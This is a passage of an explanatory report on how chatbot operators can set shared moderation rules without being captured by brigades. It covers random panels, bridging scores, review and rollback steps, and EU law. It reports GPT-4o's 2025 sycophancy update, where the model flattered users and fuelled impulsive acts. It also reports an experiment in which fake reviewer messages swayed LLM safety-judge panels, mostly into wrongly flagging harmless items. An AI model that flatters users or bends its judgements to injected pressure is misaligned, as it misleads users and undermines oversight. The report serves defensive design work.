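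The calculation also assumes that everyone invited agrees to serve. In practice, most people may ignore the invitation, while an organised group will accept every time. The next table shows the effect on a panel of 1,000 if all the group's accounts accept.

| Other users who accept | Average number of the 200 accounts on the panel | Accounts needed for an average of one-tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 | 111,000 |
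| 10% | 2 | 11,100 |
| 2% | 10 | 2,200 |

At an acceptance rate of 2%, the attack takes one-fiftieth of the resources. The group still has only 1% of the votes, although it made up 57% of the accounts that flagged the topic. Even without an attack, refusals distort the panel, because people with strong opinions about medicines are more likely to accept an invitation to discuss them.

The operator can reduce this distortion by inviting people to a general session and revealing the topics only after they agree to take part. It can also pay them, keep the session short and send reminders. It should not fill empty places with volunteers, since that would bring back the problem the lottery was meant to solve. Publishing the acceptance rate would let outsiders judge how far to trust the result.

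Paying panelists is expensive. If 1,000 people each receive $5 for a 15-minute session, one session costs $5,000 before staff time. Smaller panels cost less but are less reliable. Suppose 55% of users want the chatbot to give doses. A random panel of 25 would vote the other way about 31% of the time, while a panel of 1,000 would do so less than 0.1% of the time. A small panel can help decide whether one refusal was reasonable, but a rule that applies to a million people justifies a large panel. The operator can limit the expense by sending panels only the rules on which flags conflict or reviewers disagree, and by covering several rules in each session.

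An operator who uses a random panel still has to choose between majority and bridging, because the lottery determines only who votes and not how much agreement a rule needs. If 90% of users support rule A, a good random panel will support it by about nine to one, and the operator has to decide whether that is enough. The operator can calculate a bridging score from the panel's votes, much as X does with its invited ratings.

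### The price of consensus

Raters are slow to reach consensus, and often they never do. In the data Selvam and colleagues used, which ran to January 2025, 88.1% of the 1.85 million notes still needed more ratings, while X had rated 7.9% helpful and 4.0% not helpful. The research organisation ISD found a median lag of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note, by which time most people who would ever see the post had already seen it.

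Some notes should stay unpublished, but in most of the simulations that Truong and colleagues ran with only honest raters, more than 40% of the helpful notes were not published. The system also publishes a smaller share of notes on more divisive topics. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud, but 7.4% of those about elections and 6.7% of those about immigration. A chatbot operator should likewise expect bridging to pass rules against fraud quickly and leave its most disputed rules unsettled.

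A shortage of raters explains part of this, especially in small language communities. Notes written in Greek script had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. X published 7.8% of the Greek notes, compared with 10.9% overall. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%. A chatbot with users in many countries could have the same problem if it asked each language community to approve its own rules.

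Better drafting hasn't solved the shortage. AI systems can now write notes on X. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X rated 18.0% of AI-written notes helpful between September 2025 and March 2026, compared with 8.9% of notes by people. Most notes of both kinds never received enough ratings for a decision.

In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes. Its language model Grok writes a draft, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. A chatbot operator might develop a shared rule in a similar way. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May 2026, across 10,600 posts.

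With feedback, final versions scored better than first drafts, but only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI-written notes and 9.0% of notes by people. The researchers point to a lack of participants. The median collaborative note had five raters, the minimum needed to calculate a score, while the median note by a person had 23. Collaborative notes may also have dealt with harder posts, since 76.5% of those posts had no other note.

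The people who took part were unusually committed, with an average of 936 ratings each, compared with 252 for those who rated other notes. They were also more polarised. Even so, only 40.9% of those who rated a first version rated the second, and 21.7% rated the fifth. Because they had chosen to participate, this doesn't show how many people drawn by lot would return, but it suggests that an operator should not ask a panel to approve draft after draft. De and colleagues propose carrying ratings forward from earlier versions, using the people who rated both the old and new versions to estimate how everyone else's opinion would have changed.

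Grok also adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a note's sources, but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgment. That may be sensible for a factual note, but it would be a serious fault in a system for writing moderation rules, because whether the chatbot should give a painkiller dose is largely a question of values. A language model that revised the rule in the same way would fix its wording without addressing the disagreement over values.

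Another way to need fewer raters is to learn whose ratings are informative. Goyal, Arora and Goel propose a method that first removes the part of each rating that viewpoint explains, then gives more influence to people whose remaining judgments match the estimated quality of the notes. On heavily rated notes, it matched the accuracy of X's basic formula with 26% to 40% fewer ratings. Unlike an ordinary trust weight, it doesn't automatically reduce people's influence for belonging to the smaller camp. But it still rewards agreement with an estimate that other raters produced, and it needs a substantial rating history for each person.

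### Bridging without shared conversations

Chatbot users rarely have such a record. On X, dozens of people can rate the same note, and the software infers their viewpoints by comparing their ratings. But the 350 accounts in the painkiller example each flagged their own conversations, so no two of them rated the same conversation.

With no overlap, the software cannot infer who usually disagrees with whom. X's formula gives a rater with little history a viewpoint close to zero, which means neutral. If every account is neutral, the bridging score becomes an ordinary average, and the 200 accounts win again. Their agreement also looks like consensus among impartial people. An operator that applied the formula directly to flags would be running a majority vote and mistakenly calling it bridging.

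It could create the overlap by asking people to judge the same draft rules and invented cases. Using these instead of private conversations also avoids exposing the people who sent the flags. Anthropic's public constitution similarly came from a shared pool of statements.

A chatbot's operator might draw a panel of 1,000 people and give each person 30 cases from a set of 200. Each case would get about 150 ratings, roughly four times the median for the notes in *Two Fault Lines*. The software could use these ratings to estimate each person's viewpoint before scoring the disputed rule. Assigning the cases at random would prevent panellists from choosing only the ones they care about and make it harder for a group to plan its ratings in advance.

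This design gives whoever picks the 200 cases considerable power. If most are about politics, the software will look for agreement between left and right. If most are about medical advice, it will look for agreement between cautious and permissive users, and the painkiller rule will be much harder to pass. The operator should choose the cases before it knows which rule they will be used to judge, include several kinds of disagreement, and publish the cases afterwards.

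The operator must also decide what happens when no rule gets enough support. On X, a post stays as it was if no note qualifies. A chatbot has to either answer the mother's question about paracetamol or refuse, so one side gets its way even without a consensus. If the operator keeps the existing rule by default, a group that captured the policy last year can keep its rule with only enough support to block repeal. The operator could prevent this by making the existing rule pass the same test as its rival. If both fail, the random panel could choose between them by majority vote, provided the operator announced that procedure in advance.

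No chatbot operator appears to have published a test of such a panel, so it is unclear how well viewpoints estimated from 30 invented cases would predict disagreement over a real rule. An operator could find out cheaply by running a panel alongside its usual process for a few months and comparing the two sets of decisions, without letting the panel affect the chatbot's answers.

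## Reviewing, releasing and reversing a rule change

A rule can win support from both camps on a fairly chosen panel and still work badly when a guard model applies it to a million people. The operator therefore needs several checks between choosing a rule and applying it to everyone, and somebody must be able to stop the change at each check.

| Step | What happens | Who can stop the change |
|---|---|---|
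| Independent review | People who neither flagged the topic nor drafted the rule judge the draft and a sample of the conversations behind it | The reviewers, by majority vote |
| Test set | Engineers run the rule on saved harmful and acceptable cases | The head of testing, if the results miss limits set in advance |
| Silent trial | The rule runs on live conversations and records what it would have blocked, but blocks nothing | The head of testing or the reviewers |
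| Limited release | The rule takes effect for a random 1% of users | Any engineer on duty, without asking permission |
| Full release | The rule takes effect for everyone | A named manager who had no part in drafting it, and then the engineer on duty |
| Review date | The rule has to pass the same test as a new one | Whoever approved it, such as the reviewers or a random panel |

Stopping a change should be easy, because a delay usually does less harm than a bad release. But someone who can stop every change can also protect a rule that their own side captured earlier. Whoever stops a change should therefore publish a reason, and the people who proposed the change should be able to appeal once to a second group of reviewers.

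The reviewers should judge the draft before they learn how many people complained. In the painkiller example, users filed 1,000 flags against answers that state doses and 150 against refusals. A reviewer who sees those totals first may treat them as evidence of which side is right.

### Replacing reviewers with several models

Human reviewers are slow, so an operator may want to replace them with several language models and take a majority vote. The vote can correct some mistakes if the models make different ones. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tests whether voting still works when every model has read the same misleading message.

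The experiment used six open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and items from six safety datasets. Each model judged an item alone, then judged it again after reading a short message. The message listed six invented reviewers, who all gave the wrong verdict in the main condition and abstained in the control condition. The six models formed a panel, which flagged an item as unsafe if at least four of them did.

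The table shows how often they flagged acceptable items.

| What the models had read | Average model | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Only the item | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six reviewers abstaining | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six reviewers calling the item unsafe | 87.5% | 100% |

Voting reduced false alarms in the first two conditions and increased them in the third. For example, all six models classified the question "What's the best way to gut a fish?" as safe without the message and unsafe after reading it. Hu and Qu calculate that models with error rates this high would produce the same result even if their errors were independent. Adding more models that are equally easy to sway would therefore not help.

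The models were much easier to push towards caution. When the message contradicted a model's verdict, the model switched to "unsafe" 75% of the time but to "safe" only 17%. The share of harmful items that the panel missed rose only slightly, from 6.3% to 7.7%. But when a single message from a supposed senior reviewer called a harmful item safe, one model abandoned 99% of its correct verdicts and another 76%, while two models abandoned none.

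These models were poor reviewers to begin with, and the messages were scripted. Hu and Qu also ran a smaller test on four OpenAI models, with about 40 acceptable items from each of three datasets. Depending on the dataset, GPT-4.1-mini changed 8% to 20% of its correct verdicts, the newer GPT-5.4-mini changed 12% to 58%, and GPT-4o-mini changed 78% to 95%. An operator therefore can't assume that a newer model will change fewer verdicts. Telling a model to think independently restored only 44% of the changed verdicts in the one model that had enough of them to measure.

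Telling each model that 200 users reported an answer as harmful looks much like the message that misled the panel, though the experiment did not use flag counts. If the effect is similar, the 200 painkiller accounts could sway every model without controlling any of them. The operator should give each model only the conversation and the rule, and keep the models from seeing each other's verdicts. It can test for the effect by running the same cases with and without the flag count. Even with these precautions, models are better suited to sorting clear cases than to deciding whether a contested rule should apply to everyone.

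### What each test can measure

The test set needs both harmful and acceptable cases, because a rule that blocked everything would get a perfect score on harmful cases alone. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a small test set of this kind in *RealHarm*. They collected 68 documented chatbot failures, rewrote the chatbot's replies to remove the fault, and ran ten moderation systems on both versions.

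One system, LLM Guard, caught 52 of the 68 failures but also flagged 35 of the 68 corrected conversations. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of the corrected conversations but caught only eight failures. GPT-4o did better than either when the researchers gave it a written list of hazards: it caught 61 failures and raised five false alarms. These are the published counts. The paper's "false positive rate" divides false alarms by the number of conversations flagged, which makes the worst systems look better than they are. The systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

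Sixty-eight acceptable cases are also too few to approve a rule. A system that flags none of them could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 4.3%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, the operator needs about 600 acceptable cases with no false alarms. These cases should resemble ordinary conversations, with extra cases close to the new rule, such as the ones the drafter wrote for the painkiller rule.

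A silent trial gives a better estimate of wrong blocks because it uses real traffic. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and the rule flags 90% of harmful conversations and 0.5% of acceptable ones. In a trial on 100,000 conversations, it would flag about 590, 90 correctly and 500 wrongly. At two minutes each, reviewers could read all 590 in about 20 hours. But they would learn very little about what the rule misses, because the ten harmful conversations it didn't flag would be among more than 99,000 others. The operator has to rely on the test set to estimate how many harmful conversations the rule misses.

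Nobody reported these conversations, so they need at least the same privacy precautions as flagged ones.

A limited release shows how people react when the rule actually blocks them, such as by rephrasing the question, appealing or leaving. The operator should choose the 1% who get the new rule at random and compare them with users who still have the old one. In a system with 1,000,000 users, 1% is 10,000 people. If each has one conversation, the operator should expect about 50 wrong blocks and could easily notice if there were 100 instead. It should expect only nine correct blocks, so it probably could not tell whether the rule was catching 90% of harmful conversations or 70%.

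### How many wrong blocks are acceptable

Suppose the same rule applies to a million conversations, each with a different person. A thousand are harmful and 999,000 are acceptable. The rule blocks 90% of the harmful conversations, preventing 900 harms, and 0.5% of the acceptable ones, wrongly blocking 4,995 people. Only 15% of the conversations it blocks are harmful, even though it judges 99.5% of all conversations correctly.

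For every harm it prevents, the rule wrongly blocks 5.55 people. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse one harm is than one wrong block. If a harm is s times as bad, the rule does more good than damage when

900 × s > 4,995, or s > 5.55

| How bad one harm is, compared with one wrong block | Harm prevented, measured in wrong blocks | Wrong blocks | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad, such as a tasteless joke | 900 | 4,995 | −4,095 |
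| 10 times as bad | 9,000 | 4,995 | 4,005 |
| 1,000 times as bad, such as help with a poisoning | 900,000 | 4,995 | 895,005 |

The operator should reject the rule if it stops tasteless jokes and adopt it if it stops people from getting help to poison someone. A rule that prevents poisonings would be worth having even if it blocked 5% of acceptable conversations, or 49,950 people. It is harder to decide whether to adopt a rule that blocks questions about painkiller doses. Many people who are refused a dose can read the packet, but some have thrown it away and are caring for a feverish child.

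The value of s is a judgment about what matters, so a group that controls s can control the result without changing the test data. The operator should set s and publish it before anyone sees the results, and should also check how much the result depends on it. A rule that is worthwhile only if s is above 5.55 is safe to adopt when everyone's estimate of s is between 100 and 1,000, but not when estimates range from 2 to 20.

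The calculation treats all wrong blocks as equally bad, which can hide serious ones. If 50 of the 4,995 people were asking how to treat an overdose, blocking them could lead to deaths. The average can also hide an unfair distribution. If all the wrong blocks were in 100,000 conversations about medicines, the rate there would be 5%, ten times the overall rate. And a block prevents harm only if the user doesn't find the same information elsewhere. If half of those users do, the rule prevents 450 harms and s has to exceed 11.1.

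The operator should look for a better rule before choosing between this one and no rule. It could send the 5,895 blocked conversations to a slower second check. If that check released 80% of the acceptable ones and mistakenly released 5% of the harmful ones, the rule would prevent 855 harms and wrongly block 999 people. The number of wrong blocks per harm prevented would fall from 5.55 to 1.17.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

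An operator can carry out most of these checks and still release a bad change if it trusts the wrong result. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case, in which OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and then withdrew it. "Sycophancy" here means trying to please the user, not only through flattery but also by validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

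OpenAI updates its models partly through reinforcement learning, which uses reward signals to score the model's answers. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also made changes involving the chatbot's memory and fresher data.

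Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal based on them probably made the problem worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and since it made several changes at once, its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

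The update then went through OpenAI's usual review. Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version to compare it with the old one, and those users seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy.

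OpenAI chose to rely on the numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

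The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among the measures it uses in such tests, and it had just trained the model to earn better ones. Good results therefore partly confirmed that the training had worked, and were little help in judging whether the new behaviour was good for people. An operator that writes rules from flags makes the same mistake if it judges a new rule by whether flags go down.

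OpenAI's account mentions no brigading or Sybil accounts. Users could all have given honest feedback on the answers they saw, and the combined feedback could still have misled the company. In that case, removing fake accounts would not have helped. Bridging might not have helped either, because people on opposite sides of a dispute may all enjoy being agreed with.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results were good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, improve its other tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes offer a new version first to users who volunteered to try it. It had not announced this update because it expected the effect to be small, but it said it would now announce even subtle updates and explain their known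 limitations. In its first statement about the update, OpenAI had said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

The promise about testers' impressions matters most for a shared policy. A reviewer who thinks a painkiller rule has made the chatbot cold towards frightened parents may have no data to prove it. The operator should let that reviewer delay the release while someone designs a test for the suspected fault. The delay should have a fixed limit, perhaps a week, because an indefinite veto would give one reviewer too much power.

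### Emergencies and reversals

OpenAI could change a system prompt overnight but needed about a day to restore an earlier model. An operator can restore a shared policy written in plain text about as quickly as a system prompt, if it has kept the old version and practised switching back. If the operator has also saved new cases or retrained a classifier under the bad rule, it has to undo those changes too, so the log should link each of them to the rule that prompted it.

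Some operators appear to have had no remedy short of shutting down the whole chatbot. Of the incidents that Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed, 12% led to a complete shutdown, 19% to a patch and 69% to no change in operation. They reviewed only publicly reported failures, so these percentages may not apply to chatbots in general.

The operator should decide before releasing a rule what would make it reverse the change. For example, software could automatically restore the old rule if the new one blocks twice as many conversations as it did in the silent trial. A surge of flags should lead to an urgent review instead, because otherwise a brigade could remove any rule by complaining about it on the first day.

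The full procedure may take three weeks, which can be too long. If the million conversations in the example took place in one week, three weeks of checks would let through 2,700 harms that the rule could have prevented. Getting the rule right is worth that delay if the harms are tasteless jokes, but not if they are working instructions for poisoning someone.

An emergency rule is justified when the harm is severe and hard to undo, a staff member has reproduced it, and waiting would probably do more damage than a badly tested rule. Flags alone should never be enough, or a group could trigger an emergency by filing many of them. In an emergency, the operator could skip the silent trial and limited release, and let two authorised people approve the rule in place of the usual reviewers. They should still run the saved test cases, which takes minutes, and record the change in the log.

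The emergency rule should expire after seven days unless it has passed the normal checks by then. Renewing it under the emergency procedure would let a small group keep a rule in force without passing those checks. The same procedure can correct dangerous over-blocking, such as refusing to tell people what to do after an overdose, but it should not be able to relax a fixed rule.

Ordinary rules need a review date as well, perhaps six months after release, because medicines and guard models change and the people who objected may have been right.

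### Notice, appeals and a public log

When a shared rule changes, users should hear about it before it affects them. If the chatbot told the mother a paracetamol dose last month but refuses to today, the refusal should state that the rule has changed, link to its text and offer an appeal. It should also direct her immediately to other help, such as a pharmacist or a poison information line.

An appeal can claim that the guard model misapplied a rule or that the rule is bad. Someone who did not make the original decision should handle the first kind within about a day and correct the answer. Appeals against the rule should go to the next policy review, along with other evidence. If appeals could change a rule directly, the 200 painkiller accounts could use them to get the change they failed to get by flagging.

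Few people will appeal, so the operator should also check a random sample of blocked conversations. If 2% of the 4,995 people in the example appealed, the operator would hear from about 100. If reviewers reverse many blocks in the sample but appeals are rare, the appeal button may be hard to find, or people may have given up.

A public log lets outsiders follow each change. An entry should contain:

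- the old and new text, the date and the review date
- how many accounts and flags led to the change, and how many opposed it
- the test results and the reviewers' vote
- who proposed the change, including any government, advertiser or owner who asked for it
- any step the operator skipped, and why

Some details could help people evade a rule against, say, making weapons. The operator can leave those out of the public version and show the full entry to an auditor.

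### Measuring capture after release

The operator can also use the log to measure capture over time. A useful measure is the share of accepted changes that can be traced to the most active 1% of flaggers. Suppose 20,000 accounts flag something in a year and the operator accepts 50 changes. The top 1% is 200 accounts, and if they contributed flags to 40 of the changes, the share is 80%.

People who flag everything will turn up in most groups of flags, so counting the groups they appear in can overstate their influence. A better test is to delete the flags from the top 1% of flaggers and count how many changes would still have reached review. If 44 of 50 would have, the top 1% were decisive in the other six, or 12%. These numbers are invented, and no published figure shows what is normal for a chatbot. An operator would have to track its own figure and investigate a jump from 12% to 40%.

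Even a high figure can have an innocent cause, since the most active flaggers may be the best at finding faults. If reviewers who can't see who filed each complaint accept these flaggers' complaints as often as anyone else's, the flaggers probably deserve their influence. If reviewers accept their complaints less often but more of them become rules, something between review and release needs explaining.

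The measure misses a person who spreads her flags over many accounts, because no single account has to be especially active. The operator should therefore also calculate it with linked accounts counted as one. Each year, it should ask a random panel to judge a sample of accepted changes. If the panel would have rejected a third of them, the flaggers, the reviewers or the operator may have moved the policy away from what users want. The operator should also count the changes that no flag, test or review explains, because these could result from pressure by an owner or advertiser.

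Employees whose jobs depend on the operator may not want to report unfavorable figures. An outside auditor should be able to recalculate the figures from the original flags, with account names replaced by codes, and rerun a few decisions from start to finish.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *Measures and protection against misuse* reproduces, covers abuse of reporting systems on online platforms. If someone frequently submits notices or complaints that are "manifestly unfounded", the platform's provider must warn them and then stop processing their submissions for a reasonable period. The provider must assess each case individually.

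Most flags about a chatbot's rules probably fall outside this article, because it covers notices that report illegal content, and refusing to state a paracetamol dose is not illegal. The Act also defines an online platform as a service that stores information and disseminates it to the public at a user's request, and it is unclear whether a chatbot qualifies, since a private answer goes to one person.

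ChatGPT is a more complicated case because users can also publish customised versions of it, called GPTs. In *Between search and platform* (February 2026), Lorente and Gardhouse relied heavily on these GPTs to argue that ChatGPT combines a search engine with important elements of an online platform. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists suspensions under Article 23 among the matters it reports. This doesn't settle whether Article 23 covers ordinary chats, because the same report also covers a public forum for developers.

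Even if Article 23 did apply, it would be little use against the 200 painkiller accounts. Each filed only five flags, on a question that informed people disagree about, so they would be hard to call manifestly unfounded. The article is designed for individuals who repeatedly file baseless reports, but a brigade can succeed with one plausible report per member.

The Act's rules for very large services are more relevant. The European Commission applied them to ChatGPT because it considers the chatbot a "hybrid service" that can search the web, as Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* confirms January 2027 as the deadline. ChatGPT's search function had averaged 185.6 million monthly users in the EU by the end of September, according to OpenAI's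 *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

It is uncertain how far these duties extend beyond search. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the chat function does not always search the web, and that the Commission has not designated it separately. They compare this with Snapchat, where the Commission designated the social network but not the messaging. But OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for including the chat function. If regulators agree, the assessment could cover the guardrails that determine whether the mother gets her answer.

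The duties resemble several safeguards an operator would want anyway. An independent auditor must examine the service every year. The maximum fine for breaking the rules is 6% of global annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*. The text of the Act, which the Council of the EU publishes, requires a compliance team independent of the company's operations, whose head reports directly to top management. The company must publish its risk assessment and audit report within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential or dangerous details from the public version, but must send regulators the complete one. Approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks.

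None of these provisions requires a company to publish how many flags it takes to change a rule, or how much influence its most active users have. A chatbot with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU is also exempt from the yearly audit. Its operator would have to volunteer to hire an auditor and let the auditor publish findings the operator dislikes.
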